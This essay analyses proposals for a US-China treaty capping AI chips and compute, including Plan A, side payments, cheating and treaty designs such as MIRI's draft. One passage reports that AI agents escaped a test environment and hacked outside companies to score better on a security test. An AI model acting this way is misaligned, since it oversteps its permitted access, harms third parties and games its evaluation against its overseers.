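Some people who want a treaty oppose any freeze on compute. *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. The deal would ban the rapid automation of AI research, which they fear could produce superhuman AI within a few years, and aim to reach superhuman AI around 2040 instead. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, while those serving customers would stay private, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country would hold at least 98.5 percent of its chips at sites that the other could audit (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*). Compute would keep growing, but tradable permits would limit it to one doubling a year.

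Their first reason is that some progress will continue under any deal, and progress from chips is easier to supervise than progress from better algorithms. Anyone, including a secret project, can copy an algorithm, but new chips stay in buildings that inspectors can visit.

Extra compute would also make it easier for developers to use safer but less efficient methods. If a method that keeps a model's reasoning readable needed three times as much computing for the same result, developers with a frozen stock of chips would have to give up two-thirds of their output to use it. If the stock doubled every year, they would return to their original output in about 19 months.

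The third reason is that treaties end. *Executive summary*, a blogger's account of the scenario, argues that if the race will resume anyway, it is better to build advanced AI sooner under good conditions than later in a panic. It also argues that a complete stop would be better if the deal looked stable and more capable AI did little to help safety research.

This reason also supports the main criticism of the plan. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with firewood. If compute doubled every year and the deal broke down after four years, the race would resume with 16 times as much compute.

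Plan A is meant to make the growth reversible. Each country's rival would control switches that could disable the chips built after the deal. The new American data centres would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where their owners could not easily defend them. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the switches may not be ready in time and that the two countries might have to start with cruder ones. Neither government seems likely to put hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment within its rival's reach, either. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

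Users would give up much less under Plan A than under a freeze. A stock of 44 million that doubled every year would reach 352 million after three years, about half of what the recent trend would produce, compared with 6 percent under a freeze. Under the acceptance test, companies and their customers could live with Plan A much more easily. But the expected loss from cheating or collapse grows with every doubling, and to limit that loss governments would be relying on switches that nobody has yet built.

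## Could side payments, pressure or fear make a chip cap acceptable?

Neither payments nor pressure seems likely to bring China into a chip cap soon. The payment China has asked for is access to American chips, which would enlarge the stock a cap is supposed to limit. Pressure might work better, but widening the American lead first would probably take a year or more, and the stock would keep growing in the meantime. Fear of AI grew in both China and the United States during 2026, but both governments still seem more worried about losing to each other.

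China starts far behind. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, McGuire put Chinese models eight months behind American ones and expected China to make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power that year as American firms. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both men were defending export controls, so their estimates aren't neutral, but the gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. One reason is that Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) say in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that American chips have powered Chinese efforts to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

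The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, so a freeze today would leave the United States with roughly seven times as much. Chinese leaders could object to that for the same reason that Soviet leaders rejected a missile freeze in 1964. But they could also ask, as Prime Minister Hamaguchi of Japan did in 1930, what the stronger country would build without a treaty. If the world's stock grew from 44 million to 110 million H100s in a year, and China got only the chips it made itself, the American advantage would double to about 14 to 1. A freeze would prevent that, but it would appeal only to a government that expected to keep falling further behind, and McGuire thinks China's leaders expect to catch up.

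### What the United States could offer

Proposals for AI agreements have included four kinds of payment that differ greatly in who would benefit. Some of these payments would work against a cap.

| Offer | Who would pay | Who would gain | Would it add chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from export controls | The United States, by giving up part of its lead | Chinese AI companies and American chipmakers | Yes |
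| Chips for states that accept safeguards | Chipmakers, in lost sales to other states | Importers that accept the rules | Yes, unless a cap covers the members too |
| Benefits for poorer states | Richer states or AI companies | Poorer states | Only if the benefits are chips |
| Auctioned permits and a dividend | Companies that buy permits, and their customers | Citizens | The permits would, the dividend would not |

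China has shown the most interest in relief from export controls. When the United States and China held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls trading export relief for safety commitments "chips for safety" and thinks the United States should reject it, as it did in 2024. Singer would prefer narrow talks about how to test models for the most extreme risks. McGuire also opposes the trade and argues that China could use American chips to catch up and then ignore its promises.

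Under a chip cap the trade looks even stranger, because the payment would be in chips, which the cap is meant to limit. China would need about 11 million more H100s to reach half of the American stock. These would cost roughly $360 billion at 2025 prices and increase the world's stock by about a quarter. The two countries could reach the same ratio without any new chips if the United States gave China 7.6 million of its own, but no president is likely to propose that.

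Washington has also been selling this concession for cash. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). By December, the administration had also approved the more capable H200.

China has bought few of the second-tier chips available to it. Trump said in May 2026 that China had not approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop their own chips, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. In November Bessent described "a paucity of orders". If Beijing turns down these chips when it can buy them, they are worth little as a reward for signing a treaty. Newer chips would be worth more, but a later president could cut off the supply, as happened with Iran's sanctions relief. American policy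 is also moving away from offering China more chips. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

### Chips for states that accept safeguards

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country only if an international agency had found that it was following the agency's safety rules. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept inspections.

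Belfield would build the system in stages. Each chip would get an identity number, and a registry would record its owner from the factory to the scrapyard. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough at first. Auditors would then check random samples. Later chips could include a way to verify their location. An inspector would send the chip a coded message and time the reply, which would take slightly longer if someone had moved the chip to another continent. Members would start refusing to sell to states outside the system only after these steps.

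AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying them. Access to chips is therefore a reward that arrives in instalments, like the fuel oil for North Korea, and suppliers can stop selling if the buyer breaks the rules. Few countries need to take an active part, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

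The offer to China is much weaker. Belfield expects that the agency would probably start without China, because the Chinese and American governments are generally hostile to each other, China is angry about export controls and the United States fears espionage. His agreement would at least give China a path back to buying the best chips, which the current controls do not. But that path is worth less if China prefers to make its own, and Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage countries to make their own chips and to smuggle them. He also expects complaints that it unfairly divides states into those that may have the chips and those that may not. Large buyers without suitable regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it most.

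The agreement also restricts who may buy chips but doesn't limit how many they buy, so a member in good standing could keep expanding indefinitely. To support a cap, the members would have to set a total for each importer and count new purchases against it.

### Poorer states and citizens

Belfield's agency would also share the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg see that history as a warning, because technology and trained staff from the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s sometimes ended up in weapons programmes.

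Donors could reduce this danger by sharing access to chips while keeping ownership of them. Reserving 1 percent of the world's AI compute for hospitals, schools and researchers in poorer countries would set aside the equivalent of about 440,000 H100s. This would not add to the stock of chips, and the owners could end access for any state that broke the rules. The hardware would be worth about $14 billion, nearly three times what donors have pledged to the ozone treaty's fund since 1991.

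It's less clear what the donors would get in return. India and China could have undone much of the ozone treaty by making their own CFCs, but most poorer countries cannot make advanced chips. Their cooperation would matter mainly because companies could otherwise move data centres there to escape the cap. Export controls might prevent this more cheaply than payments, but they would not make the treaty seem fair.

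In *AI 2040*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, governments auction the permits that companies need to add compute and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. For example, if the United States sold permits for another 32 million H100s at $5,000 each, it would raise $160 billion, or about $470 for every American. The companies would pass some of this cost on to customers. Without an auction, scarcity would enrich whoever already had the chips. The EPA worried that giving CFC quotas to existing producers would enrich them in the same way.

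A dividend might help a cap survive in Congress, but it would give Beijing no reason to sign. It could also weaken the cap over time. Once voters expect an annual payment, a government that wants to increase it may be tempted to sell more permits, although selling fewer would raise the price of each one.

### Pressure first, or pressure as a threat

McGuire wants the United States to widen its AI lead over China before it bargains. He sees three ways to change China's attitude: loosen export controls and hope for good behaviour, tighten them as far as possible, or wait for an AI disaster to shock China into cooperating. He prefers tightening them. He thinks closing every loophole could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on the United States.

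A lead measured in months can grow by at most one month each month, even if the country behind makes no progress. So reaching a lead of eighteen months would take at least ten months, and reaching twenty-four would take at least sixteen. If Chinese developers kept improving at half the American pace, those times would double to twenty and thirty-two months. Even in ten to sixteen months, the world's stock of chips would grow two- to threefold on recent trends. This delay matters a lot to anyone who wants a cap because they think dangerous AI may be only a few years away.

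McGuire also says that the hacking capability of AI models is doubling every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes American models four times as capable at hacking as Chinese ones, and a two-year lead makes them 64 times as capable. China might respond by negotiating, but it might also spend more on chips and espionage. The United States would also have less reason to accept limits if it were that far ahead.

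In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, expect China to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to get a deal that binds both countries.

Invented figures can illustrate the difference between the two strategies. Suppose that under a cap China would lose 15 because it could no longer catch up, and gain 5 because the United States would be limited too. Suppose also that China would lose 12 from American pressure.

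| | China signs | China refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | −10 | 0 | Refuse |
| Pressure that continues either way | −22 | −12 | Refuse |
| Pressure that ends if China signs | −10 | −12 | Sign |
| Pressure continues, but China no longer expects to catch up | −9 | −12 | Sign |

The third row represents a conditional threat and the fourth represents McGuire's strategy. In the fourth, China loses only 2 by accepting the cap because most of its hope of catching up is already gone. The second row shows that pressure can hurt China badly and still fail. This would happen if Beijing concluded that the controls would stay whatever it signed and that it could still catch up by making its own chips.

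A conditional threat based on chip controls would have the same problem as paying in chips, because ending the controls would let China buy more chips. Pressure on ordinary trade would avoid this problem but put other business at risk. The two governments have a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

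### Are chips a good source of pressure?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that export controls provide much leverage. Strong demand makes smuggling profitable. Developers can also improve models with better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a cheap, highly competitive model despite the controls. And a country may gain more from spreading useful AI through its economy than from having the single best model.

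Chatham House, a London think tank, also faults the US government for changing its policy. Trump scrapped President Biden's main rule on chip exports in May 2025 and later allowed sales of the H200 with a 25 percent tariff, while Congress worked on a bill to tighten enforcement. A threat is less convincing when allies and rivals cannot predict whether the government will carry it out. Chatham House would combine chip controls with limits on large training runs, checks on who rents computing through the cloud, and restrictions on what users can ask the most advanced models to do.

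The DeepSeek example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chatham House accepts that the controls do limit the computing available to Chinese companies, and DeepSeek might have done better still with more chips. But if algorithms are replacing chips as the main source of progress, that would make a chip cap less effective, as well as a chip embargo.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China likes the idea of AI arms control because it plans to break the rules. American courts would make American companies comply, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. A slowdown would also help whichever country was behind. They compare this with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. (By their own account, the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the part of the article that discusses verification.)

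McGuire also expects China to break an agreement, but he describes its attitude differently. He says Chinese strategists see arms control as a trick that strong powers use to preserve their advantages, and believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a 2026 Townhall column, reports a similar view from Beijing. When the columnist brought up Cold War nuclear cooperation, a Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". But a government that planned to cheat would have less to fear from signing. The two accounts are consistent only if China wants to help write international rules but does not want a treaty that would limit its own AI.

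In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, responds to the cheating argument by saying that a deal requires shared self-interest but not trust. An AI system that escaped control and caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so the party has a selfish reason to prevent one. But the think tank also suspects that Beijing thinks such a system would most likely come from an American company. If so, self-interest would lead China to want strict limits on American companies, but it could still cheat on its own limits.

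A better reply is that cheating could be detected, and that a small amount would hardly change the balance between the two countries. If China secretly added a tenth to its stock, it would have about 440,000 more H100s, and its total would rise from 14 to 15 percent of the American one. The naval powers lived with cheating on a similar scale when Japan built overweight cruisers. New START let American inspectors check Russian missiles, which counts against Dodge and Hochberg's further claim that arms control treaties made it harder for the United States to learn about the weapons they covered.

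The reply works less well if the treaty is supposed to prevent dangerous training runs. In principle, 440,000 H100s could complete a run at MIRI's proposed limit in under 40 minutes. Cheating that a government could ignore in a contest for power might still be enough to cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Fear of AI and fear of a rival

Fear of what AI could do makes a cap more attractive to leaders because a cap reduces the threat. Fear of losing to a rival has the opposite effect, since it makes the chips seem more valuable and the possible loss from cheating look larger. There is a good deal of evidence of both fears from 2026.

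On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training after the incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked other organisations' systems. Both companies largely resumed training after strengthening their safeguards.

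That month, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had more than 1,300 signatures by September. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter did not ask for an immediate pause or mention a cap on chips.

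In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower AI development, according to Goldstein and Salib. Their warnings deserve some weight because they know the technology well and a slowdown could cost their companies a lot of money, although they also kept developing it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that these executives often blame China for the race even though the strongest pressure seems to come from other American companies. If that is right, the United States could ease much of the pressure with rules at home, where most of the world's AI chips are.

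The American government put more emphasis on China. On 8 September, when asked about a pause, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But officials had acted on some fears about AI itself. In June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, which took them off the market for weeks, and the administration set up an unpublished system for reviewing powerful models before release. Both steps mainly addressed misuse by hackers and foreign governments, and they covered American models but not Chinese ones.

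On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. Its voluntary steps include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding". The accord left open the possibility of later laws, but company heads who had asked for a slowdown weeks earlier did not get one. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

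The White House presented the meeting as an answer to Americans' fears about AI. Many communities also oppose new data centres, and the opposition is bipartisan. It may be as much about electricity bills as about dangerous AI, but a politician who wanted a chip cap could use either concern. American voters similarly helped bring about the naval treaty because they were tired of paying for battleships.

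### What Beijing has said

Chinese leaders have called for keeping AI under control while complaining about American restrictions. When President Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization earlier in the year, he called for AI that is "always under human control". Around the start of September, a post from China's state broadcaster set two conditions for talks with the United States. The talks should separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and any rules should apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress considers both conditions workable, partly because American companies already face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese models do.

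Beijing gave up nothing by making these statements, and "human control" can mean several things, including control by the party. Actions that required a sacrifice from China would be better evidence. The clearest sign of serious concern so far is probably technical work. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's.

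Trump and Xi have made some small agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. It also reports progress on military crisis communications. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. But he also said that the United States opposed global rules that could hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

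Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. In 2024 the two countries agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 McGuire predicted that they would probably not accept such a limit for any other military capability. If Bessent described the new agreement correctly, it goes further than McGuire expected.

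However, keeping a human in charge of military decisions doesn't require either country to give up any chips. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

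## What would a chip agreement look like if drafted on each treaty's model?

The past treaties suggest three designs for a chip cap: fixed shares, as with battleships in 1922; a freeze on yearly output with extra time for the weaker side, as with CFCs; and the same ceiling for both sides, as with missiles in SALT II. Between two states as unequal as the United States and China, only fixed shares would preserve the leader's advantage, so the leader would probably accept that design most easily. The drafts that researchers have written for AI mostly provide for tracking chips and controlling their use, and follow none of these models because they set no national totals.

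### Two unequal states

States A and B are invented. A holds 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year. B holds 15 units, and its stock grows by half every year. The starting gap is close to the real one between the United States and China, but the growth rates are only for illustration. The three designs would work as follows:

- The 1922 design caps A at 100 units and B at 15. For five years neither can add to its total, but each can replace worn-out chips with new ones of equal capacity.
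- The Montreal design limits how much each state adds in a year. A freezes its additions at 50 units, the amount it added in the year before signing. B has a three-year grace period, then freezes its additions at the amount for the last of those years, about 17 units.
- The SALT II design gives both states a ceiling of 100 units.

| A / B, in units | Stock after 3 years | Stock after 5 years | Growth forgone by year 3 | Growth forgone by year 5 | Likelier to refuse |
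|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 800 / 51 | 3,200 / 114 | – | – | – |
| 1922 | 100 / 15 | 100 / 15 | 700 / 36 | 3,100 / 99 | B, if it expects to catch up |
| Montreal | 250 / 51 | 350 / 84 | 550 / 0 | 2,850 / 30 | A |
| SALT II | 100 / 51 | 100 / 100 | 700 / 0 | 3,100 / 14 | A |

(The Montreal figures ignore wear. If every chip lasted five years, A's stock would level off at about 250.)

Under the 1922 design, B's stock would stay at 15 percent of the size of A's. Without a treaty, that figure would fall below 4 percent within five years if the trend continued, so B should sign if it expects the trend to continue. But if B expects to triple its stock every year, it expects to overtake A before the end of the fifth year, and it would see the same treaty as keeping it permanently behind A.

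People disagree about which forecast China's leaders would believe. The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will see itself as falling behind, because it leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. One of the scenario's creators replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, the United States might want one instead.

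A chip treaty could not copy the ten-year building holiday of 1922 exactly, because chips wear out much sooner than battleships. If every chip lasted five years and nobody could replace any, A would have about 77 units left after three years and B about 10. Both would have none after five. B would lose a larger share because its stock has grown more slowly, so its chips are older on average.

The Montreal design is much harder for A to accept, because A would have to stop accelerating at once while B could grow at full speed for three years. Richer countries could accept a grace period for poorer countries' CFCs because more refrigerators there did not threaten their security.

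An equal ceiling is worse still for A, because it would stop A immediately and B only late in the fifth year. Raising the ceiling to 200 would not fix this, because A would reach it in one year and B would need more than six. SALT II could set equal limits because the two sides already had similar numbers of missiles and bombers.

### Chips or computing capacity?

A cap on the number of chips would have the same weakness as the 1972 freeze on launchers, because it would let computing capacity keep growing. Suppose A has 100 chips of one unit each and replaces a fifth of them every year. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price of computing at 30 percent a year, so if the price of a chip stays the same, each year's chips are about 1.43 times as powerful as the last. After five years A would still have 100 chips, but with a capacity of 330 units. If B started with 15 units and could not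 make or buy better chips, it would still have 15.

Chip counts are also a poor measure of the balance between states. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping export controls, uses a deliberately generous forecast in which the Chinese company Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output would still fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips are better and improving faster.

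Under a cap on computing capacity, A would have to retire 20 units of old chips to install 20 units of new ones, much as the 1922 treaty made navies scrap old ships when they finished new ones. A could cheat by keeping the old chips in a warehouse, so MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

A treaty that limited capacity would need an exact formula, as the naval treaty needed a definition of displacement. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI text on a book's companion website, offers one:

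score = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. A chip that performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers gets the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting its speed in a different format. Inspectors could test a chip's speed more easily than navies could weigh a rival's ship. Astral Codex Ten reports that US rules allowing some chip sales to China have, since January 2026, required chipmakers to have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported.

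Which chips a cap covers can matter as much as the formula. CNAS (2026) converted the exports those rules allow into Nvidia H200 equivalents. The total was nearly 900,000 if the government approved only the chips on which it collects a 25 percent fee, and 2.3 million if it approved every chip the rules allow.

Capacity, like tonnage, is still a rough measure of strength. The formula leaves out software as well as memory, which affects how fast a chip can run a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, A's 100 units could do as much after three years as 2,700 could today. A cap on capacity would therefore slow AI progress but not stop it.

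### Buying ahead

Under the Montreal design, B has a strong reason to buy extra chips just before its freeze. If it buys another 10 units in the third year, its yearly allowance rises from about 17 units to 27. By the fifth year it has 114 units, the same number it would have had without a treaty, instead of 84.

Averaging the baseline over three years would cut the increase in B's allowance by two-thirds. Using a year that had already ended would remove the incentive completely. But B added only 5 units in the year before signing, so it would have to slow down sharply when its grace period ended. The negotiators could instead cap the baseline, as the ozone treaty did for CFCs.

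A cap on the total stock has a similar problem if states can keep buying until inspectors count their chips. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to declare their larger clusters. If a treaty turned those declarations into national limits, which MIRI's draft does not, A could add about 26 units in that time at its usual pace, more than B's entire stock. The naval powers avoided a rush to build before signing by dating their building holiday from the day Hughes proposed it, almost three months earlier. The shortage of chips would also limit a rush to buy before the count.

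### Chips in other countries

If a treaty counted only the chips inside each country, companies could put more of them abroad. Suppose A's companies build data centres with 60 units in state C, which has not signed. A is still within its limit at home, but its companies control 160 units. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American companies already build abroad where electricity is cheap, building is easy and governments offer incentives, and each new site creates another opportunity for smuggling.

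Counting chips by owner would bring those 60 units under A's limit. But B could still rent computing from companies that belong to C, and those chips would count towards neither limit. A treaty would therefore have to count rented computing or keep chips out of countries that refused to join. MIRI's draft bans chip sales to those countries. It lets them rent chips in member countries, where inspectors can check how the chips are used, although it suggests that members could ban this too.

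### What nobody counts

Any cap also encourages states to use computing that it leaves out, most obviously ordinary phones and laptops. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten. No government could link that many in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, the project proposes capping it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI. On current trends, the need for this would not arise until the mid-2030s.

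Small groups of AI chips are a more immediate problem, since MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. If training became three times as efficient every year, the same work would take a third as much capacity as the year before, and the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one after three years to provide the same protection.

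A state could also connect many modest sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. They therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. It concludes that as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, finding hidden chips will become impractical before inspectors lose control of known sites or new production. It cites a count that found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them.

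Even a modest undercount could decide whether B signs. If A hid 15 percent of its stock, the hidden chips would have as much capacity as everything B owned. The problem should shrink with time, however, because hidden chips wear out, and A could not replace them if inspectors kept track of every new chip.

### What the MIRI draft limits

Only two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production. One is MIRI's. Under Article VI of that proposal, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factories that make its processor and memory to the data centre that installs it. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

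Article VI treats chips differently from the machines that make them:

| Sale of | To another member | To a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval is the default | Refusal is the default |
| Chip-making equipment | No default; the treaty's executive council must agree unanimously | Refusal is the default |

The commentary on If Anyone Builds It explains that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many. The drafters worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Suppose country B buys 20 units of chips and quits the treaty. If chips last five years, B will then have none left. If B instead buys equipment that can make 20 units a year, it will have 100 units after five years and can keep replacing them.

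The executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, so each could block the other's purchases of equipment. China would gain easier access to finished chips but would need American consent to import the machines it wants for its own industry, a poor deal for a government trying to become self-sufficient. The version on the book's website has a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority, so neither country would have a veto.

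A paragraph found only in the version by Scher and colleagues lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would leave room for replacements and "modest expansion" but prevent stockpiling. In the example, A and B have 115 units between them. If a fifth wore out each year, making 23 a year would keep the total steady.

However, the paragraph does not divide those 23 units between the two states. Sales between members are approved by default, so A could buy most of the units if it paid more. The drafters can leave the division open because their main limit is on training runs, but a government worried about its rival would probably insist on a set share for each state, as the naval powers did.

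### How the limits would end

Most proposals cover imposing limits in much more detail than lifting them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed how treaties end, covering earlier agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, and the environment. None contained a test for deciding whether its limits had achieved their purpose. They mainly set out how long the agreement would last and how a dissatisfied member could leave. The table compares some of these agreements with MIRI's draft and Finke's own proposal.

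| Agreement | Length | How a member can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until someone gives notice | Two years' notice, without a reason |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | If "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests |
| START I | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Same reason, six months' notice |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | After four years, with one year's notice |
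| MIRI's draft | Unlimited | "Extraordinary events", 12 months' notice, and the loss of its larger chip clusters |
| Finke's proposal | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | "Extraordinary events", four months' notice |

Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the computing used for training AI, and looks for a condition that would let them raise the limit. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race again. A period without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Approval by a council of experts might reflect the danger more accurately, but governments could disagree with the experts about which risks matter.

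Since no test is ready, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to write one. The test would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on a test within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer and left binding limits to the later Montreal Protocol. Finke would instead set limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI develops much faster than ozone loss did.

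The four months' notice is meant for a situation where a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the naval treaty worked fairly well while nobody could leave.

MIRI's draft is designed instead to deter a member from leaving in order to race. A departing member would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment during its one-year notice period, and other members could still take military action against it if it tried to build superintelligent AI after leaving. These terms would discourage withdrawal, but they might also discourage governments from joining.

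The two proposals also give bargaining power to different states. Under Finke's, a state that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed test and wait for the agreement to expire. In the example, this would suit A, because a year later it would have 200 units and B would have 22.5. Under MIRI's, loosening the main limits would require agreement in the executive council, so a state that benefited from the limits could keep them in place long after the danger had passed. The critique of *AI 2040* finds a similar gap in that plan, which has no procedure for settling disputes between Washington and Beijing over what to allow. One of the plan's creators replied that its structure would still be better than the current situation, and invited critics to propose something better.
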